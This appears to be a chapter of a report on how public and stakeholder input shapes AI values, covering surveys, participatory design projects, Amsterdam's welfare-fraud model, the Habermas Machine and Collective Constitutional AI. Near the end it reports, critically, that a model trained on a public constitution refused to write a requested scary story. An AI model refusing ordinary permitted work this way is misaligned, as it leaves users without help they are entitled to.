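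In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) sorted the contents of 1,309 system prompts into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style and its safety rules. They then surveyed 109 users, who saw real examples. For each of three topics, participants picked up to five of thirteen values from research on value sensitive design. They chose privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability most often. Afterwards, they rated the importance of each of the thirteen values on a five-point scale.

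Neumann and colleagues also gave participants 100 points to divide among ten possible benefits of system prompts. On average, safety and security received 16.3 points and accuracy 16.2, while giving the AI a suitable identity or role came last with 6.1. Participants differed a great deal in how many points they gave safety and security, with a standard deviation of 10.4.

Of the users surveyed, 89% wanted some information about system prompts, but they differed on what kind. The full text was preferred by 27% and a summary by 23%, while smaller groups wanted other things, such as an explanation. A company that published a summary could therefore say it had met a demand that nearly all users shared, even though about a quarter of them wanted the full text.

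When asked about arguments against publishing system prompts, 73% of participants also accepted that doing so could create security risks. Since 89% wanted some transparency, at least 62% held both views. They may have judged the benefit worth the risk, or they may simply have agreed with two reasonable statements, because acknowledging a risk did not require them to give anything up.

### Rating, ranking and paying a price

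Someone who rates values separately can give all of them the highest rating. Mowshowitz similarly argues that few people would disagree with OpenAI's five new values, but that "they are also frequently in conflict". A poll on them would probably find overwhelming support, but OpenAI would still not know what its model should say when honesty would hurt someone.

Hitzig and colleagues asked participants to rank the replies to a request, then rate six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also add and rate their own criteria. One request was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The criteria with positive ratings included leaving out moral or religious commentary and including relevant Islamic context, two criteria that no chatbot could fully satisfy at once.

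The formula used to combine the ratings affects whose views count. Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This can give one person with a strong preference more weight than 16 people with a mild one. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8, but a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10, and that nobody else saw, contributes 10. The researchers also made a shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria per request, but warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

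The researchers tested the scores against rankings from 982 people, who each ranked three replies to each request: the original favourite and two rewritten versions of it. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into a single order for each request, the scores matched about 75% of the comparisons. Combining the rankings hides dissent. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one reply, a score that favours it fully matches the combined ranking, even though 40 people disagree.

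Ranking makes people choose, but only between the options they are given. For instance, OpenAI says its participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Researchers would have to include those risks in the choice to learn how participants would weigh them against allowing erotica.

Suppose a hospital asks patients and doctors to rate privacy and safety from 1 to 5, and both groups give both values an average of 4.7. The hospital then has to decide whether to keep an AI scribe's recordings for 30 days, so that staff can trace mistakes, or delete them once the doctor has signed the note. It asks both groups how many serious errors per 10,000 consultations the recordings would have to reveal to be worth keeping. The typical patient says at least eight, and the typical doctor says at least three.

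| Serious errors revealed per 10,000 consultations | Patients choose | Doctors choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete | Delete |
| 5 | Delete | Keep |
| 10 | Keep | Keep |

Patients and doctors disagree only if the recordings reveal between three and seven errors. Based on the ratings, the hospital would expect them to agree in every row. If it had instead asked them to rank privacy and safety, patients might have put privacy first and doctors safety, and the hospital would have expected them to disagree in every row.

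The hospital can now run a trial and count the errors. If the count is one or ten, there is nothing to negotiate. If it is five, the hospital can try to make keeping the recordings more acceptable to patients, perhaps by letting only an independent safety team open them, and then ask patients for their threshold again. If the threshold falls to five, both groups will accept the same product.

Questions about trade-offs also have a weakness. Few patients have thought about how many medical errors a recording would have to prevent to justify making it, so some will come up with a number on the spot. That number may also change if the hospital mentions that the supplier's staff can listen to the recording.

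### Missing people and second thoughts

The participants in these surveys do not represent everyone whom AI affects. In the study by Neumann and colleagues, 44% used AI at least daily and only 12% had not known that system prompts existed. OpenAI's participants had to read English, which excludes most of the world's population. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the percentages more precise but would not make the samples more representative.

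These surveys cover policymakers least. Pew, OpenAI, Neumann and colleagues, and Jakesch and colleagues did not treat them as a separate group, although policymakers decide which rules developers must follow. A survey of policymakers would have to separate ministers from regulators, because the two can disagree, as the UK's health department and medicines regulator did over intelligible AI.

Most answers are also first thoughts, because a participant who ranks replies to twenty requests has little time to reconsider any of them and hears no objections from people who ranked them differently. OpenAI concluded that it needed methods that give participants more context and more time to deliberate. *Collective Constitutional AI* is one attempt to go further, by training a model on principles that members of the public helped write.

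What people say they want also doesn't reliably predict what they will do. In the system-prompt survey, 60% wanted information when they first used a chatbot, but they might not read it, since many of the data workers Katie described click past long consent forms. Developers' actions are also hard to predict from their views. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, most practitioners who thought their system affected the public had not involved the public. To find out whether a company would delay a release to make its software safer, researchers would need to see what it did when a rival was about to release first.

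## What individual projects show about handling value conflicts

Surveys can show that patients and doctors want different things from a product, but researchers have to follow individual projects from the first meeting to the finished system to learn what happens when the two groups have to share it. A well-documented project can show how a stakeholder's objection became a feature, or at what point it got lost. A single failure also refutes the claim that a method always works.

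Individual projects cannot show how often a method works. A method that works half the time would still succeed in all of four randomly chosen projects one time in sixteen. Published projects also aren't a random sample, because researchers mostly write up their own.

### Autonomy in a lung-disease app

People with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, are prone to flare-ups that can put them in hospital. Patients using an app called Aerial answer twelve questions and measure their blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. The app then estimates their risk of a flare-up and gives advice, which ranges from doing breathing exercises to contacting a healthcare professional immediately.

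If the app sends people to the doctor too readily, it adds to the pressure on the health service, but if it waits too long, patients may suffer. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) used Aerial to test a way of deciding on such trade-offs in workshops.

The researchers began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients, and turned the dilemmas it raised into three fictional scenarios. Three people from the researchers' own institute then discussed how the app should behave in each scenario. One said that a patient "shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". They also debated whether the app should consider smoking. One participant thought smokers who felt judged would hide the habit, while another worried that an app that ignored smoking would treat only the symptoms. The researchers identified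 ten values in this discussion and continued with three: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare.

Ziegfeld and colleagues made the values specific by using the research literature to break each one into "contributors", measurable things that strengthen or weaken it. For autonomy, these included the patient's knowledge of the illness, chance to make decisions, and adherence to treatment.

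A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD came to the next workshop. They chose the most important contributors and ranked them on a board. For each contributor, they put coloured chips on every point of a five-point scale to show what advice would be acceptable there. Green meant care at home, yellow meant taking medication and red meant contacting a professional that day. They then considered how the contributors might interact.

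An earlier pilot of this workshop produced the clearest example of a design implication for autonomy:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Value | Patient autonomy |
| Contributor | Therapy adherence, on a scale where 5 means the patient does not comply |
| Usual advice | Take medication for moderate pain |
| Design implication | If adherence is at 5, advise a patient with moderate pain to see a doctor instead |

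The participants reasoned that a doctor could explain why the medication was important and find out why the patient wasn't taking it. An engineer could build this rule, but it is a strange way to represent autonomy, because a patient who has read about a drug and decided against it could get the same score as one who keeps forgetting to take it. Autonomy had started out meaning the patient's say over treatment, but it became a measure of whether the patient follows instructions. If more patients had taken part, they might have noticed this, but the only participant with COPD in the later workshop was also a doctor.

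The participants did correct another mistake. The researchers' cards included pain but not shortness of breath, which the participants said was a much more typical symptom of COPD. They wrote a new card for it and made it one of their top three.

The participants also agreed that when contributors pointed to different advice, the app should follow the most cautious. If three contributors would each send 10% of patients to a professional, independently of one another, the app would then send about 27% (1 − 0.9³). They also thought that staff shortages should not limit a patient's care, so they resolved the conflict between well-being and pressure on healthcare almost entirely in favour of well-being. No health insurer was present, and one might have disagreed.

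Ziegfeld and colleagues report no change to Aerial. They were testing the method, and they still do not know how to turn the chips on the board into numbers a model can use.

### Diaries of a language model's mistakes

The participants at the Dutch institute found it hard to name values and said that a list of common healthcare values sometimes helped. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) provided no list because they did not want to influence the answers. They asked 12 researchers who used language models in their work to keep a diary of model replies that "didn't quite fit the situation". Two weeks later, the researchers met in small groups to work out why these replies had bothered them.

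One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked the model for help with code and got solutions described as "bulletproof" that did not work. A third wanted advice on protecting participants in a mental health study, and the response suggested that leaving out people in crisis was inconsistent with the study's approach. The groups used incidents like these to identify values such as research integrity, reliability and human care.

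Participants had already tried to adjust the model's behaviour by rewording their requests, adding examples or starting a new chat so that earlier material would not interfere. None of them changed the model itself, and one had no interest in learning tricks for writing prompts.

Participants in the workshops sketched the controls they wanted, including a world map showing which places an answer drew on, filters for dates and languages, and a slider for trading one value off against another. One participant proposed a daily limit on use. Some groups thought the right response to a bad fit was sometimes to stop using the model.

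The diaries uncovered problems that a question about "fairness" could easily have missed, such as the American slant in the slavery literature. The sketches are less convincing for handling conflicts between people. A slider works when a user chooses the tone or sources of their own answer, but not when a model's behaviour also affects someone else, because the two people cannot set the same slider differently. Arzberger and colleagues did not build the controls, and they recruited the 12 participants through their own academic networks.

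### A score for the distance between values

A factory that tracks its workers' location cannot let each worker choose how much they are tracked. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a method for writing requirements that involve monitoring people and for finding the value conflicts those requirements may cause. In its example, a system uses GPS to track workers in dangerous areas.

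An engineer first writes the requirement in a restricted form of English, which makes it less ambiguous and forces the engineer to list everyone it concerns. Each stakeholder then picks one of 56 values and explains the choice in a sentence. In an example, a worker picks freedom and does not want the system to identify individuals. A manager picks authority and wants to find out after an accident who was accountable. The product owner picks health and wants to protect the workers.

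The psychologist Shalom Schwartz placed these 56 values on a two-dimensional map, with compatible values close together and opposing values far apart. HM-Req measures the straight-line distance between two stakeholders' values and scales it so that 0 means no conflict and 1 means the greatest possible conflict. The natural way to do this is to divide by the largest distance on the map:

conflict score = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²] / largest distance

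Suppose the worker's value is at (1, 8), the manager's is at (7, 0), and the largest distance between any two values is 18. The distance between the worker's and manager's values is √(36 + 64) = 10, so the score is 10/18, or about 0.56. With Schwartz's real map, Pfister and colleagues got 0.55 for the worker and the manager, in the highest quarter of possible scores, and about 0.27 for the manager and the product owner.

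The score is based on the assumption that people whose values are far apart in general will also disagree about this particular requirement, but they may not. The worker and the manager could both accept a system that tracks numbered tags and reveals names only after an accident. Two people who pick the same value get a score of 0, even though a worker who chooses security might mean security from dismissal and an owner might mean security from robots. The map is also only approximate, because Pfister and colleagues did not have Schwartz's underlying data. They call the score a naïve baseline for deciding what to discuss first, and warn that a low score does not rule out a conflict.

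Another problem is that the software averages the scores of all the pairs and shades the requirement a deeper red when the average is higher. The worker and the manager alone score 0.55. If two more stakeholders join and choose the same value as the manager, three of the six pairs score 0.55 and three score 0, so the average falls to 0.275. The requirement then looks half as contentious, even though the worker is outnumbered three to one. Basing the shade on the highest score instead would avoid this, much as a value dam lets a small group's strong objection count.

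Pfister and colleagues made up the three stakeholders' choices to illustrate the method. They also surveyed 17 people, mostly researchers and engineers, and 16 found the tool potentially useful. This is encouraging, but the respondents were judging a demonstration, and nobody has yet checked whether high scores predict conflicts in a real factory.

### A car that passes too close

HM-Req compares what stakeholders say they value. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) look for situations involving self-driving vehicles in which values will conflict, even if nobody has thought to mention them.

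In this project, a conflict is a situation in which, given what a vehicle believes, none of its options clearly meets its goals better than the others. Developers start with rough assumptions about what stakeholders value. They model a typical encounter, including each party's goals, beliefs and possible actions, and use a computer to search for conflicts that could arise. They then show the conflicts to stakeholders, correct the model and repeat the search.

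A car may overtake a cyclist at a legal distance and still frighten them. Developers can look for such cases by simulating a car that gives little weight to other people's comfort, then showing cyclists the resulting scenarios with different lighting and road surfaces. A cyclist might say that what bothers them is spray from the wet road, which the developers had left out of the model.

Developers will not foresee everything, so Rakow and colleagues also want vehicles to keep records while in use and people to be able to report bad experiences. If a car has recorded only its speed and distance, developers may be unable to explain a cyclist's complaint about spray. They would then add road conditions to the records and to the model.

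Once they understand the conflict, they can change any of three things:

- **What the car believes:** add sensors or software that recognise signs of a cyclist's discomfort.
- **What the car can do:** disable close overtaking of cyclists.
- **What the car aims for:** give less weight to travel time and more to overtaking distance.

The proposal also limits which conflicts a car may settle alone. On a motorway, it might be free to balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic, as long as the journey takes no more than 20% longer. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver.

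Asking the driver is sensible when the driver is the one affected. If a similar rule governed overtaking in a town, the car would ask a driver in a hurry about a cyclist's comfort. The framework allows for other authorities, such as a remote operator, but somebody has to choose them. Rakow and colleagues did not consult cyclists or build a vehicle, so the example explains how the method should work but does not test it.

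### Letting stakeholders' models vote

An older project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), went further and put stakeholders' judgements directly into an algorithm. The researchers spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Someone has to choose which organisation receives each donation. Choosing a nearby organisation saves the volunteer a long drive, but always choosing the nearest can leave others with very little.

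Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff took part. Each participant built a computer model of how they would choose who receives a donation. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three possible recipients, this rule gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

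Suppose there are five models. Three of them favour short drives and two favour organisations that have received little food.

| Candidate | Three models rank it | Two models rank it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby shelter | First | Third | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 |
| Food pantry | Second | First | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |
| Distant school | Third | Second | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

The pantry gets the food, although three of the five models put the shelter first. The Borda rule often favours a compromise like this, but it can also produce odd results. If the school is closed that day, only two candidates remain, and a first place earns one point. The shelter then wins by three points to two, so the food goes to a different place because a school that would not have received it is closed. Choosing a voting rule is therefore also a decision about values, as is choosing how many models each group gets.

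Lee and colleagues found that participants were confident their models represented their beliefs. They trusted the combined algorithm, considered it fair and became more sympathetic towards the non-profit. When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the managers made decisions.

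A test on past data cannot show whether volunteers would keep accepting the longer drives. Lee and colleagues also found that how people build their models may influence the beliefs the models capture. The algorithm only made recommendations, so the non-profit's staff still made the final decisions.

The project had the advantage that the participants all wanted the food delivered. They disagreed about how far to drive for the sake of equity, which a vote can settle. It is harder to see how a vote among the models could have resolved the conflict if the recipients had objected to having an algorithm at all.

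### Amsterdam's welfare check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would choose which applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with errors and save €2.4 million a year.

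The city was unusually careful. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, and left out gender, nationality and postcodes. It consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people on welfare. City employees first presented the plan to the committee in autumn 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled. After the committee commented, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the committee told the city to stop altogether. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that using an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

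On that figure, the city would score about 32 honest applicants for every fraudulent one. The city went ahead, and could answer that caseworkers already screened every applicant and that the model was meant to detect serious errors as well as fraud.

### Three ways to count a wrong accusation

The city then had to decide how to define fairness for the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version, which show how much the model's apparent fairness depends on the definition.

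| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which is reasonable given how intrusive they are. But the choice depends on values, and someone who wanted a flag to mean the same thing for everyone would have chosen the second measure. When the groups differ in how many applications really need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

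The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by the city's measure, and it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the past cases in the training data, for example by giving less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had needed investigating. The gap almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to full-time parents on another measure.

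In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Under the plan described in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a member of the enforcement staff would check the model's results. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. It was also biased in a new direction, as women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

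Lighthouse Reports offers a partial explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model's threshold for flagging someone was probably too low. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

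### Whether the consultation worked

The consultation partly succeeded in finding faults. The Participation Council got variables removed, and Pulitzer Center quotes van der Vliet as saying that possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. The pilot did show bias, although the council could hardly have predicted that it would be against women and Dutch nationals.

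Consulting the committee failed as a way to share decisions, because the committee could influence which variables the model used but not whether the city used the model. In Arnstein's terms, its members could advise while officials kept the right to decide. Bad results, not the committee's letter, ended the project about twenty months later. Even then, the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted roughly another year to improve the model. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued despite the committee's objection to the whole idea.

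De Koning doubted that the committee would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, since the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile them. Still, a committee of 15 could not be sure of speaking for about 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom might have accepted a model that actually spared people needless investigations. That is a good argument against giving one committee an automatic veto, but it does not explain why the city asked for its view so late. By autumn 2021 the city had been working on Smart Check for about two years.

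The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the pilot only the month officials planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the city's many procedures had obscured political questions, such as whether profiling people is justified at all.

A brief record of the project can make the consultation look better than it was. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, says the Participation Council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". This is true of the variables, but the sentence omits that the Participation Council had asked the city to stop. The atlas of 131 participatory projects relies on public documents, so its entries could be misleading in the same way.

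A test the city had set itself did bind it. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, and the city measured the bias and released the results to reporters. Groot Wassink also expected political parties to criticise him if he carried on. The publicly known condition for stopping gave the welfare recipients' concern about discrimination a force that their letter had lacked. It could not do the same for their objection to profiling, because no test result could have confirmed that objection.

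Stopping the pilot also did not resolve the old conflict. The city went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Asked about discrimination in the existing system, van der Vliet said the committee had always pointed it out. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by 2025.

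## What experiments show about discussion and public input

Amsterdam could not run its welfare project both with and without the Participation Council's advice and compare the results. In experiments, researchers can compare groups that go through a structured discussion with groups that don't, or train two copies of a model on different principles and see whether they behave differently.

### The Habermas Machine

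The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator built by Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public reasoning. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Participants never talk to each other. A group of about five spends 15 minutes on each question:

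1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick a winner. The system repeats this to produce several winners.
4. Participants rank the winning statements, and the group's favourite goes back to everyone for criticism, again in private.
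5. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms. Participants rank these too, then choose between the best new statement and the earlier favourite.

Like WeBuildAI, the system combines rankings by a vote, but its voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that an earlier version added up how strongly each person was likely to agree with each statement. That could reward people for exaggerating, whereas a ranking records only the order of their preferences.

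To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this result does not show that the AI would beat an experienced mediator. The AI's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

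The criticisms helped as well. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, they also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions that ignored them, so their preference wasn't only because they had put more work into the revised statement.

### How far people moved

People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their own positions before and after. They scored each group by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's. A group split three to two scores 20 points (60 − 40), and a group split four to one scores 60 (80 − 20).

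The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides moves a group's score from 20 to 60, so the average would rise by about this much if one person changed sides in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Participants reported no change in their own view after 60% of discussions, and said it was closer to the group's after 30%.

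Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change. Merely learning what others think therefore probably does not explain the shift. But these people could not reply to each other either, so the experiment does not show that the AI works better than an ordinary conversation. Views also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests the mediation mattered more than who did it.

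The researchers estimated that the minority made up 29% of participants and had a weight of 29% in the first statements, rising to 36% after the criticisms. Participants still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions and heard no experts. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and for making it easier to seek asylum from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change, perhaps because people had already been arguing about it for years. Participants gave their final positions straight after each session, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

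### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández (2025) objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the necessary result of a discussion. People who deliberate may instead discover that their positions are irreconcilable, and Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". Participants write alone, so they never have to defend their reasons to anyone who disagrees. The designers also controlled the agenda by having a language model generate the questions and removing those likely to provoke offensive comments.

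The complaint about the agenda is the easiest to answer because, as Palomo Hernández accepts, a group could bring its own question. Tessler and colleagues also partly answer the complaint about agreement, pointing out that a group statement can describe a range of views and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement.

But if so, high endorsement is weak evidence that a group agrees on what to do. Doctors and patients might all endorse a statement that an AI scribe should keep recordings "no longer than necessary, while recognising concerns about safety", and still disagree about when to delete them.

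### Later experiments with AI facilitators

No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments. The closest extension is by other Google DeepMind researchers, who let people talk to each other. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to discuss how to divide a real $7,200 donation among charities. In the larger of two studies, each of 225 groups held one five-minute discussion without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators.

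The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although messages were no more evenly divided among the three people. A company that judged such a tool by a satisfaction survey would have concluded that it worked.

There was little disagreement to remove, since the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first discussion. Groups also had a reason to agree, because closer agreement gave them more influence over where the money went.

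The facilitators did affect some of the decisions. When one of them took part, groups gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points lower than without a facilitator. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated and formalised unusual proposals, which may have made those proposals seem more reasonable. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and checking nine charities made a chance finding more likely, but the difference is too clear to dismiss as chance for that reason. A facilitator can therefore influence a group's decision without increasing agreement within the group.

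AI facilitators have done better when people need to share information. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups with an AI facilitator shared about three more facts than groups without one, while human facilitators made no significant difference. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups found the correct answer to a task without help, and 26 of 46 did with either of two AI facilitators. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) concludes from recent live studies that facilitation rarely improves consensus.

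These results fit the view that sharing information narrows differences about facts more than differences about values, as with the disagreements over AI and jobs.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Even if people agree on how an AI should behave, training may not make it behave that way. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested this by training a model on principles from the public. They used Constitutional AI, in which a model picks whichever of two answers better fits the principles in a written constitution, and training favours that answer.

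For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic's own account, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, says that people in pilots without this requirement submitted confused and off-topic statements. The requirement made the answers more usable but excluded people who knew little about AI and might still be affected by it.

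Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give the average as 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per statement.)

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. Participants cast about 38 votes each, so on average they had voted on at most one in seven of these, and nobody voted on the finished constitution.

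Participants voted on the statements without discussing them or hearing each other's reasons. Anthropic calls this process "online deliberation", but it was closer to a survey in which respondents could write some of the questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation could have produced a more considered result. They also think participants should have seen examples of how a model behaves, which OpenAI's survey later provided.

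### Choosing statements that both groups support

Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. To choose the principles, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200.

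| | Group A | Group B | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | (720 + 40) / 1,000 = 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 70% | (560 + 140) / 1,000 = 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Statement 1 would win an ordinary vote, but statement 2 wins on group-aware consensus. Multiplying gives the two groups equal influence, so group A's larger size cannot make up for group B's opposition.

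Neither statement would have got in under the real experiment's cut-off of 0.723. To pass, a statement needed agreement from about 85% of each group if both supported it equally, or from at least 72.3% of group B if everyone in group A agreed. In the example, 56 people in group B could therefore keep out a statement that the other 944 people supported. This protects a minority in much the same way as a value dam, except that people can block a statement simply by not agreeing with it.

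The researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a similar constitution. Dividing the same people into more groups makes it harder for a statement to pass the same cut-off. A statement with 85% support in each of three groups, for example, would score only 0.61.

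*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is unfair where a minority votes differently enough to form its own group, but right about minorities spread across both groups. Suppose 5% of each group are blind and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, which is easily enough for inclusion. The public constitution did include a principle on accessibility for disabled people, but only because enough other people voted for it.

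### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles and shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

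They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the principles.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
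| Helpfulness, relative score from human raters | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, relative score from human raters | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Using the public's principles did not make the model less capable, but the harmlessness result is less clear. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's account reports no significant difference. The table in Huang and colleagues' paper labels the row "harmfulness", although the text treats it as harmlessness. A 22-point gap on their scale means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons, so the difference is small either way.

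The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test. The test asks questions that the text does not give enough information to answer, such as which of two people is bad with computers, and checks whether the model answers with a stereotype. The improvement was especially large for disability and physical appearance. The emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result. Anthropic describes the overall difference as "clear but small". The researchers compared only one model of each kind, so it is hard to say how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

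On a test of political opinions, the public's model gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality. If so, following the public's wishes made the model's answers less like the public's, and testing whether a chatbot shares people's opinions is a poor way to test whether it follows their wishes.

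Some individual answers changed in ways that participants may not have expected. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model answered that it had no view. But the public constitution also included an instruction to choose the response that is "least scary", and when a user asked for a very scary story, the model refused. People who voted for an AI that isn't scary probably did not want it to refuse to tell scary stories. The researchers chose prompts likely to reveal differences, so these examples do not show how often such differences occur.

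Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that changing the principles can change a model, but weaker evidence that the public got the model it wanted.

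The experiment had at least one effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had used this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution. Most of the consultations described earlier achieved less. But participants were told in the instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and Anthropic decided which of their principles to adopt.

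### What dropping divisive statements leaves out

Huang and colleagues left out two statements that failed to win support from both groups. One would have had the AI put the common good before individual rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare.

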